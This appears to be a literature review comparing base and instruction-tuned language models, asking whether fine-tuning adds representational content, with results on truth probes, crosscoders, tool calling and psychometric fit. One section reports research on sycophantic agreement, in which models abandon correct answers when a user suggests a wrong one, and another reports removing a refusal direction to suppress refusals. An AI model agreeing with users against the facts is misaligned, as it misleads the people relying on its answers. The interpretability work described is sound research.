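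The benchmark table includes a different SFT pair, whose results don't suggest richer representations. Qwen3-0.6B lost 12 points on multilingual MTEB and gained at most one on the other two tests. Contrastive training did not remove the gap here, so post-training may have destroyed content or made it harder to recover. It may have weakened the model in languages that were rare in the tuning data, which would fit the small gains on code and BRIGHT and the near-equal results that Luo and colleagues found on English retrieval. But the paper gives only the average over all MTEB tasks, so we can't tell whether the loss is concentrated in particular languages or affects sentence similarity.

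The three-level analysis doesn't explain the loss either. After contrastive training, the Qwen3-0.6B pair had a one-to-one match of 0.916 on general exam questions, despite the 12-point gap in performance.

### Embedding models trained with instructions

"Instruction-tuned" means something different for embedding models. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) introduced INSTRUCTOR, which takes a description of the task along with the text. INSTRUCTOR improved on GTR, the model it started from, but GTR was already an embedding model. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024) notes that INSTRUCTOR was trained on 330 tasks with a contrastive loss. Its training data therefore directly specified which texts should have similar vectors. Ordinary SFT trains a model to write answers, so INSTRUCTOR's improvement over GTR is not evidence that SFT improves representations.

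Comparisons between finished retrieval models can confuse the effects of instruction tuning with those of retrieval training. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that Promptriever, built on the instruct version of Llama-3 8B, scored almost twice as high as Lion, built on the base version. The paper suggests that starting from the instruct version could have helped, since instruction tuning may include examples resembling the test, such as questions about code. But Promptriever's training data also contained retrieval instructions, and the two models used different losses and forms of attention. When *Promptriever* (2024) applied its training recipe to other starting models without adjusting it, they performed comparably, which suggests that the retrieval training matters more than the starting model.

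## What changes inside the model

Base and tuned models store facts at the same layers and token positions, and separate true statements from false ones along nearly the same direction. A probe or edit made for one often works on the other. Tuning has more effect on refusals and other behaviour expected of an assistant, and on how strongly the output depends on information already in the base model's vectors. A few results suggest that tuning adds new content, but a change in how the model encodes the same information could also explain them. Only the experiments on facts, truth and refusal include a model with no further training after SFT.

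The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has goes back to studies of BERT and similar models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite Merchant and colleagues (2020) among the papers that found that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers and leaves the lower ones largely intact. They cite Zhou and Srikumar among those that found that the weights stay close to their original values. Fine-tuning could still add new content, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on one particular distinction. Minder and colleagues consider the evidence for mere reuse inconclusive.

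### Where the models store facts

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 and with Meta's Instruct version. They showed each model four labelled examples and then a statement to label TRUE or FALSE, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then used activation patching, replacing the model's activations at each layer and position with those from a run on "The city of Paris is in France." The places where this pushed the model towards TRUE show where it stores the information it uses to label the statement.

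The maps of the base and SFT models were almost identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. The correlation was 0.997 on the set of facts that occur in the SFT data. The maps look a little more alike than they are because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, but the strongest effects still occur in the same places.

Two models could still store different things in the same place, so Du and colleagues also moved vectors from one model into the other. Putting a base model's vector into a tuned model almost always changed the answer as expected, but putting a tuned model's vector into the base model often did not. They conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after tuning and that tuning adds new ones.

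This failure is the most direct evidence here for new content. But the facts weren't new, because the base model's vectors could change its answer at the same positions. A more modest explanation is that tuning changed the format. The tuned model's later layers may be able to use both formats, while the base model's can use only the old one. Even a difference in vector length might be enough to explain the failure. Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of another model, Gemma 2 2B, had longer vectors than its base version.

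Fitting a linear map from the tuned vectors to the base vectors, using other statements, would help decide between these explanations. If a converted vector produced the expected answer in the base model, the failure came from a difference in geometry. If it didn't, either the new representation contains something the base model's lacks or a linear map is too simple to convert it.

### A shared direction for truth

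To find a direction that separates true from false statements, Du and colleagues subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$t = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} h(s) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} h(s)$$

$T$ and $F$ are the sets of true and false statements, and $h(s)$ is the vector at the last token of the prompt. A simple probe then classifies a new statement by how far its vector points along $t$. The researchers built the probe from five datasets and tested it on a sixth, taking each in turn. Averaged over the six, its accuracy was:

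| Vectors to classify | Probe built from the base model | Probe built from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| SFT | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Instruct | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The probe trained on the base model worked slightly better on the tuned models than probes trained on those models did. It also worked better on the tuned models than on the base model. The difference was largest for statements about cities, where the probe scored 81.1% on the base model, 85.3% on the SFT model and 95.9% on the Instruct model. Tuning seems to have moved true and false statements further apart along a direction that already existed in the base model.

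The change is at least partly geometric. The difference between two average vectors is rarely the best linear probe, because it ignores how widely the vectors spread in each direction. A fitted probe might extract more from the base model and close the gap. The gain from SFT alone is also only one or two points.

Adding $t$ to a vector, or subtracting it, can change the model's answer. Du and colleagues measured how far this edit moved the model toward full confidence in the opposite answer, as a percentage of the total distance. Edits using the base model's direction covered an average of 74% of that distance in the base model, 82% in the SFT model and 78% in the Instruct model. The same edit had a slightly larger effect after tuning, as one would expect if the later layers had come to rely on this direction more. But the difference may depend on how confident each model was before the edit.

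Both tests use the model's representations from just before it writes TRUE or FALSE, so the direction may partly encode the word the model is about to write. Testing the direction on the same statements in ordinary prose, where no label follows, would show how much of it concerns truth.

### Refusal

Refusals changed much more. Du and colleagues took the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests and looked for the layer and position at which this direction affected refusals most. Then they removed the direction while the model read harmful requests, and added it while the model read harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of replies that began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry":

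| Model and requests | No edit | Model's own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmful (direction removed) | 21 | 17 | – | 17 |
| SFT, harmful (direction removed) | 99 | 79 | 79 | 99 |
| Instruct, harmful (direction removed) | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| Base, harmless (direction added) | 1 | 59 | – | 59 |
| SFT, harmless (direction added) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
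| Instruct, harmless (direction added) | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity to those of the two tuned models. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards.

This is convincing for the Instruct model but less so for the SFT model. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so its later layers evidently still respond to that direction. Removing the base model's direction from the SFT model had no effect, but even removing the SFT model's own direction left it refusing 79% of harmful requests. The low cosine similarity is also hard to interpret because the most effective layer and position may differ between models.

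Du and colleagues report that the reverse transfer does work, since a refusal direction from a tuned model can make the base model refuse. The base model's later layers must already be able to turn that signal into a refusal, so tuning may mainly have taught the model to produce the signal when a request is harmful. Tuning would then have added a connection between things the base model could already represent. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model's vectors already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in some other way, such as by topic. Probing them for harmfulness, with the topics matched, would test this.

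The researchers also investigated a change in the model's confidence but found no explanation for it. They examined entropy neurons, which make the model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which token is most likely. Mostly the same neurons played this role before and after tuning.

### Features shared by both models

Researchers who look for a truth or refusal direction are testing one distinction that they chose in advance. They can search for many distinctions at once with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of a model's vectors as a sum of only a few of them. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular topic or a type of request.

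Autoencoders trained on base models can usually reconstruct the vectors of instruct models, as Du and colleagues note. This suggests that tuning keeps most of the base model's features, because an autoencoder trained on those features should do badly if tuning had replaced them. The autoencoders do badly on some models, such as the first Gemma 2B, whose weights changed an unusual amount during tuning.

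Good reconstruction supports the view that the two models share most of their content. However, it can miss new features that account for little of the variance, as a linear map between models can, and it does not show that the shared features work as before. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, proposes that the transfer works because the feature space stays relevant while the distribution of features changes, rather than for the more obvious reason that the vectors themselves barely changed. The tuned model would then keep the base model's features but use them differently.

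### Crosscoders and the search for new features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, which makes it better suited to finding features that only one of them has. For each text it computes a single set of feature strengths $f_j$, then uses them to rebuild both models' vectors:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

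Each feature has one direction in the base model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$, and another in the chat model, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the $b$ terms are constants. If a feature helps rebuild only the chat model's vectors, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" when its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

The original version of the method found many chat-only features, which looked like concepts that tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues traced much of this to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

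$$f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The sparsity penalty can create false chat-only features in two ways. One is by erasing a feature's weak contribution to the base model. Suppose a concept contributes a length of 1 to the chat model's vector and 0.1 to the base model's. For a fixed feature strength of 1, training chooses each direction's length $s$ to minimise the squared error plus the penalty, $(c-s)^2 + 0.4s$, where $c$ is the true contribution. The best length is $c - 0.2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.8 and the base direction has length 0, so the concept looks chat-only although it is present in both models.

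The penalty can also split a concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If the two are always active together, they incur exactly the same total penalty as one shared feature, so the penalty does not favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To catch both errors, they developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple that best explains the base model's vectors:

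$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2$$

They divide this by the corresponding number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They apply the check separately to the part of the base vector that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed, so they can tell which of the two errors occurred.

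The original crosscoder, trained on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them failed the check. A crosscoder with a different training rule, BatchTopK, initially found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. BatchTopK helps because it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts, so splitting a concept into several features wastes a place. It also has no penalty that could erase a weak direction.

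### What the surviving features respond to

Many of the surviving features concern the situation of an assistant. One activates strongly (57.1) when a user asks "When were you scared?" and much less (15.7) when a user asks "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusal. One of these activates on the remark "I really don't like french people!" but not at all on a question about building a bomb, while a different feature activates on requests for harmful instructions. Other features correspond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and the length of the reply the user wants.

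The chat model uses these features. Minder and colleagues took a vector from the base model, added the chat-only features, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured how far its next-token predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK crosscoder's top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. Using all of the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over whole replies, so the crosscoder misses much of what tuning changed.

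The surviving features are good candidates for new content, and they are more convincing than a rise in cosine similarity because the researchers looked for them in the base model. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that has become active in different situations. For example, a base model trained on many interviews may well have a feature for questions about someone's feelings, which tuning could have narrowed to questions about the assistant's feelings.

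Latent Scaling can also miss concepts that the base model encodes, because it checks the base model only along the chat model's direction. If the base model encodes the same concept at right angles to that direction, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ will be close to zero and the feature will wrongly appear chat-specific. A crosscoder can in principle give such a concept one feature with a different direction in each model, but it may not always do so. A linear probe trained on the base model's vectors to predict each feature's activation would find the concept in any direction. If neither this probe nor a small nonlinear network could predict the feature's activation on "When were you scared?", the case for new content would be much stronger.

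About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that the chat template puts around each turn. When the researchers used the chat model's vectors only at those markers and the base model's vectors everywhere else, they closed as much of the gap as with the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. These markers appear rarely or never in a base model's training data, so the base model has had little training in gathering information about a request there. A probe at a marker could therefore find information that tuning added at that position, even though the base model already encoded it in the words of the request.

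### Tool choice

The clearest case of a change in use comes from tool calling, in which a model writes the name of a program to run, such as one that looks up the weather. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's vectors over a few requests that need the same tool. To read a new request, they chose the tool whose average had the highest cosine similarity to the request's vector. They compared this readout with the calls that the models actually wrote, on a public benchmark:

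| Model | Correct calls, base to tuned | Correct readouts, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% to 92% | 75% to 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% to 95% | 61% to 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% to 90% | 82% to 53% |

Tuning raised the share of correct tool calls by 80 to 90 percentage points, but it did not make information about the right tool easier to read from the models' vectors with a probe. In Llama, tuning made that information harder to read this way.

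Wu and colleagues gave the base models the opening of a correctly formatted call to test whether they had failed only because they didn't know the format. The Gemma base model still failed. The base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well with or without the opening, so tool calls don't always require tuning.

The readout doesn't prove that the base models had already chosen a tool, because a small text encoder that saw only the request, not the list of tools, identified the right tool 81% of the time. The base models' vectors may encode only the request's topic, such as the weather, and the model may learn during tuning to connect that topic to the right name in the list. Tuning would then still change how the model uses content it already has, but this change would be more substantial than learning to report a choice it had already made.

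Tool averages from one version of Gemma 3 4B also worked on the other. When both versions received the same plain prompt, the transferred averages kept 78 to 93% of the accuracy that each version reached with its own averages at two middle layers. The transfer was much weaker when each version used its own template.

At the last layer, the base model's averages still worked almost as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own, but the tuned model's averages reached only 31% on the base model, compared with 57% for the base model's own. This asymmetry resembles what happened when Du and colleagues moved facts between models, and it has a plausible geometric explanation. Each token has an output direction, and the model gives the token a higher score the further the model's last vector points in that direction. Wu and colleagues built directions from one tool's average to another's and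 found that these aligned with the target tool's output direction 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly in tuned models as in base models.

Adding such a direction to the last layer's vector also switched the tool more often in most tuned models than in their base versions. With 15 tools, and judging by only the first token of the name, the switch worked for 83% of pairs in the tuned Gemma 3 4B and 48% in the base version. For Llama 3.1 8B, it worked for 81% and 66%. Stronger alignment is one reason to expect this, but each version received directions built from its own vectors, so the edits weren't the same. Also, when a model is about to write a tool's name, its last-layer vector must favour that name, so the stronger alignment partly follows from the fact that tuned models write better calls.

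Wu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features specific to individual tools, but the number of these features didn't rise with the improvement. The smallest base model, Gemma 3 270M, had more of them than its tuned version, even though steering it was ineffective. Counting features is therefore a poor way to measure how rich a model's representations are, at least for this task.

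### Attention heads that carry a stated opinion

Tuning can also strengthen one part of a computation and leave the next part unchanged. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a model responds when a user suggests a wrong answer. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly without the suggestion but got wrong after a line such as "I believe the answer is (B)."

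To find the attention heads involved, they patched one head's output at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the suggested one, the head's effect is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

An effect of 1 would mean that this head alone accounts for the entire change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads in the first 17 layers pass on the opinion, and later heads retrieve an answer. The later heads do the same when there is no opinion and the researchers only swap the letters of two options.

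Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model. They changed the added line to "The answer is (B)" for both versions because "I" has no settled meaning for a model that hasn't learned to play one side of a conversation.

| Heads | Among the ten strongest in both versions | Correlation of effects | Mean effect of the ten strongest, base | Mean effect of the ten strongest, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
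| Early (pass on the opinion) | 7 | 0.68 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late (retrieve the answer) | 9 | 0.96 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Both kinds of head already exist in the base model, so post-training didn't create the mechanism. It barely changed answer retrieval but more than doubled the effect of the strongest early heads.

The doubling is probably somewhat overstated. The early averages cover only the ten heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model, and heads picked for a high value in one model tend to have a lower value in another. A line fitted to all the early heads gives a smaller increase, with a slope of 1.33 for effects in the tuned model against those in the base model. The tuned model also received its prompts in a chat template, while the base model received plain text. A template that separates the user's words from the model's own could change how much weight the model gives a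 stated answer.

A larger effect could arise because a head writes a stronger signal or because later layers respond to it more. The experiment measures only the combined result, so it can't separate a change in geometry from a change in use. But it is evidence against new content, because the same heads pass on the suggested answer in both versions. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding from Prakash and colleagues' 2024 case study of entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things mentioned in a text and the information given about each. In that study, fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms that the base model already had.

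### Changes in how the model uses earlier words

Other work suggests that tuning changes how models attend to requests. According to *Automatic or Controlled?*, Xuansheng Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that instruction tuning adjusts attention heads to capture relationships involving the verbs in instructions, and rotates the knowledge in feed-forward layers towards the tasks users ask for. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that putting an instruction before a sentence changed attention within the sentence in tuned models but not in base models. The rotation changes the geometry of the knowledge, but it can also align different knowledge with the directions that later layers use.

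*Automatic or Controlled?* itself tested how models respond when a word comes up again. The models had to label nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times with other words in between. The researchers measured how much the log-probability of the right label gained on the wrong one between the first appearance and the fourth. They then looked for heads whose attention to the earlier appearances best predicted this gain, and switched off the top ten:

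| Model | Gain with all heads | Without the ten selected heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | – |

The base models lost about two thirds of their gain, while the instruct models lost less than a tenth. Most of the tuned models still attended to earlier appearances of the word more than chance would predict, so the information remained available to them, but their answers depended on it much less than the base models' answers did. This is evidence that, in this case, tuning changed how much the models used that information.

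The result is less certain for the instruct models than for the base models. In the instruct models, attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted the gain, so ranking heads by that attention may have missed the ones that mattered. The researchers also point out that post-training might have taught the models to avoid repetition in general.

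## What the models' outputs show

Base models need very little tuning to answer like an assistant, which suggests that they already have most of what the answers require. Tuned models' outputs are not generally more like human behaviour than base models' outputs, and in the largest comparison they are slightly less like it. Neither result shows whether tuning enriches a model's representations, because output probabilities can change while the information in the hidden states stays the same.

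### How little tuning is enough

LIMA's 1,000 training examples also improved its responses to unfamiliar requests. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 responses and found that 43 of the prompts resembled training examples. They added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other seven and rated 45% of these 20 responses excellent, compared with 50% of the original 50. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests, but LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

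In experiments with a smaller LLaMA model, training on more varied prompts and better answers improved the model's responses, while adding more examples of the same kind helped little. We would expect this if tuning mainly teaches a style. However, ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness, so the experiments could have missed gains in accuracy.

Lin and colleagues (2024) got base models to follow instructions without changing any weights, using a careful prompt and a handful of examples, according to *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They also compared next-token probabilities before and after tuning. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025), most of the shifts affected stylistic tokens such as transitional words, and the knowledge in the answers came from the untuned model. Counting shifted tokens can understate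 the effect of tuning, though, since a single token at the start of a reply can determine whether the model refuses a request.

Alajrami and colleagues tuned base models on about 123,000 examples with instructions they had damaged by deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling some of the words, or by inserting extra ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.4% on school maths problems after this training, the same as after training on intact instructions. The untuned model had already scored 56.3%, so this benchmark was a weak test of whether the damage mattered.

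### Training on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, researchers trained base models on the LIMA data with every instruction replaced by an empty string. They also trained models on single tasks, such as writing a poem for a given title. A language model then compared each model's responses with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, with a correction for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%.

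| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained on answers alone gets no examples of which answer belongs to which request, so it must rely on links between the two learned in pretraining. Some training answers begin by restating the request, but removing those restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged. A model tuned on poems also wrote recipes and biographies when asked for them.

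To test for such links directly, the researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to an answer to a different instruction. The Llama-2 base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test is fairly easy, since a model can often pick the right answer by its topic. But the results show that the base models could already match instructions with answers, even though they rarely wrote such answers themselves.

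The researchers also got Llama-2 to follow instructions without training it at all. They wrote three rules by hand, which gradually raise the probability of ending the reply, penalise repetition and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. They then multiplied the base model's probability for each token $w$ by the rules' probability:

$$P(w \mid c) \propto P_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\, P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid c)$$

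The rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, nearly half of the way to parity (50%). They don't change the model's weights, so its hidden states for any given text stay the same. This is the clearest evidence that outputs can improve greatly without any change in representations.

One possible objection is that the base models' pretraining data may have included instructions and answers. The developers of this OLMo model didn't intentionally include instruction-tuning data, and the model's results were similar to Llama-2's. If base models learned to match requests with answers by training on stray examples from the web, they would still have learned it before SFT.

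### Gains that grow with more examples

In other experiments, tuning changed more than the format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on benchmarks for specific tasks. Each doubling of the examples multiplied performance by about the same factor, a relationship called a power law. According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), the models' formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while their reasoning continued to improve.

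Suitable post-training also made the models much better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

That conclusion is fair as a claim about what models can do, but higher scores may not reflect richer representations. The new knowledge more plausibly counts as added content, but learning to use some new facts might not change how the model represents the words and texts it already knew.

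*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that critics have exploited the hypothesis's vague terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Its measure, the length of the program needed to reach a given score, is more precise, but it can't separate the strong form of the claim from the weak form either, because a long program may add content that the base model lacks or make content it already has easier to reach.

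Some gains in reasoning may also come from reinforcement learning after SFT. In experiments with OLMo 2 1B, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* found that a small amount of SFT on form alone taught the model the output structure, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

### Why outputs and representations can part

The multiplication in the rules experiment also gives a general way to describe tuning. As long as the base model gives every token some probability, we can write the tuned model's probabilities as

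$$P_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid c) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\, g(w, c)}{Z(c)}$$

where $g$ is the factor by which tuning favours or disfavours a token, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many comparisons with people use a word's surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w \mid c)$, which is high when the model didn't expect the word. Taking logarithms gives

$$S_{\text{tuned}} = S_{\text{base}} - \log_2 g(w, c) + \log_2 Z(c)$$

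Suppose two words in a news story have surprisals of 3 and 6 bits under the base model, and people read the second more slowly. If tuning halves the probability of both, the surprisals become 4 and 7 bits and predict the difference in reading time equally well. If tuning instead divides the first word's probability by eight and the second's by two, the surprisals become 6 and 7 bits, and the difference in surprisal shrinks from 3 bits to 1. That could happen just because the first word is slang that an assistant seldom uses. The model's middle layers could still encode the meaning of both words as before.

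A model's written answers depend on the same probabilities. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model much better at reporting a judgment, or make its reports less humanlike, without changing what a probe could extract from its vectors.

### Predicting reading times

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested how well language models' surprisal predicts the time people spend reading each word. They fitted one regression using word length and frequency and another that also included surprisal, then scored each language model by how much its surprisal improved the fit. One set of reading times came from eye tracking and the other from people who revealed a text word by word.

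| Tuned model | Training | Eye tracking, base to tuned | Word-by-word reading, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | SFT | 9.08 to 11.18 | 7.61 to 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | SFT | 8.53 to 9.06 | 5.35 to 5.49 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | SFT | 9.93 to 9.35 | 6.45 to 5.30 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Includes RLHF | 9.93 to 8.91 | 6.45 to 5.83 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Includes RLHF | 10.33 to 8.97 | 6.41 to 7.07 |
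| LLaMA-2 13B | Includes RLHF | 9.44 to 9.13 | 5.44 to 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Includes RLHF | 8.21 to 8.67 | 4.51 to 5.60 |

Tuning raised the score in eight of these 14 comparisons, but in only seven of 20 on two measures of the model's uncertainty before each word. Results for the models with SFT alone were also mixed. On surprisal, both Falcon models improved and GPT-3.5 got worse, although the GPT-3 model used for comparison may not be its exact starting point. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF may do more harm than SFT, but they note that the models also differ in other ways. Aw and colleagues also reported mixed reading-time results.

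The paper also compares the tuned models with the trend among base models, which is a harder standard to meet. Base models that predict text less well tend to predict reading times better. On the eye-tracking data, for example, a small GPT-2 model scored 15.23, while LLaMA-2 70B scored 8.21. Tuning made most of the models worse at predicting the texts, so their scores should have risen if they had followed the trend. In 32 of the 34 comparisons, the tuned model scored below it.

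But a small base model and a tuned model can predict a text badly for different reasons. The small model hasn't learned enough about rare words and constructions, whereas the tuned model may assign too much probability to the kind of text an assistant would write. Falling below the trend is therefore good evidence that tuning distorts the probabilities of ordinary prose, but not that the model understands it less well.

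Prompts can partly shift the probabilities back. Prompts worked well when they were based on the idea that people process sentences only as thoroughly as they need to, but the tuned models still scored below smaller base models.

### Judging whether a sentence is plausible

Plausibility tests come closer to measuring meaning. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7 billion parameters on pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and counted how often the plausible sentence had the higher total.

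| Implausible sentence | Mistral, base to tuned | Falcon, base to tuned | MPT, base to tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny") | 0.82 to 0.73 | 0.79 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 0.95 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Unlikely object ("The actor won the battle") | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.91 | 0.93 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

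Only three of the nine differences were significant. After fine-tuning, Mistral did worse on the nanny sentences and slightly better on unlikely objects, and Falcon did worse on the impossible sentences. Much of the loss on the nanny sentences came from active sentences, and less from passive ones such as "The boy was tutored by the nanny". A general loss of knowledge about nannies should have affected both similarly.

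The researchers also prompted the models to choose the more plausible sentence. On the nanny sentences, Mistral's accuracy with the best prompt rose from 0.63 before tuning to 0.84 after it, while its accuracy measured from sentence probabilities fell by 9 points. The base model's 0.82 from probabilities was close to the tuned model's 0.84 from answers. The simplest explanation is that the base model already contained the knowledge, and tuning moved it from the probabilities of plain sentences to the answers to questions. Fitting a linear probe for plausibility to each version could test this.

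However, prompting was unreliable. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any prompt, even after tuning, although their probabilities separated the sentences well.

A second experiment tested whether context can make an odd sentence acceptable. For example, "The girl had a little beak" makes sense after a sentence about her dressing up as a canary. In at least 90% of cases, each model gave the key word (here "beak") a higher probability after the helpful sentence than after an unrelated one, such as a sentence about a cute child. Tuning lowered this percentage slightly in all three families, by 7 points for Mistral, 2 for Falcon and 4 for MPT. *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, a short paper by Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues on the same models, contrasts its results with the reported gains in matching brain activity.

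### Predicting people's choices

The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers far more kinds of behaviour. The researchers assembled Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people and succeeds the dataset used to train Centaur. They gave each model transcripts of experiments and measured the probability it assigned to each person's actual responses.

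Released models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families nearly always predicted people less well than their base versions. The gap, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference in average loss divided by its standard deviation), averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with vision. These effects are small, since even 0.2 counts as small by a common rule of thumb. But the gap has widened across generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have continued to improve.

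The chat template doesn't explain the gap, because the main results use plain text for every model, and adding the template made the tuned models' predictions worse. Overconfidence could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. If tuning only sharpened the probabilities, each model's top choice and accuracy would stay the same, but accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of options also fell after post-training.

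The largest gaps were in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from text, and that post-training replaces these with correct answers. A tuned model that avoids a common logical error will predict people's answers less well, but it hasn't lost any understanding of the question. Psych-201 also includes word-similarity judgments, which would be more informative about meaning, but the paper groups them with other language tasks.

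These comparisons don't isolate SFT. Fine-tuning on answers can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's choices, predicted people's behavior better on new tasks from Psych-201 (average effect 0.28, standard error 0.10). Instruction tuning instead uses answers that an assistant should give. Whether fine-tuning makes outputs more human thus depends heavily on the answers in the training data.

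### Variety among simulated people

People within a group also differ in how they think about the same word. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether groups of simulated people show such conceptual diversity. They simulated different people by varying the sampling randomness or by describing a person in the prompt. The models named the colour they most associate with a word, twice for each simulated person, and judged which of two animals or politicians is more similar to a third.

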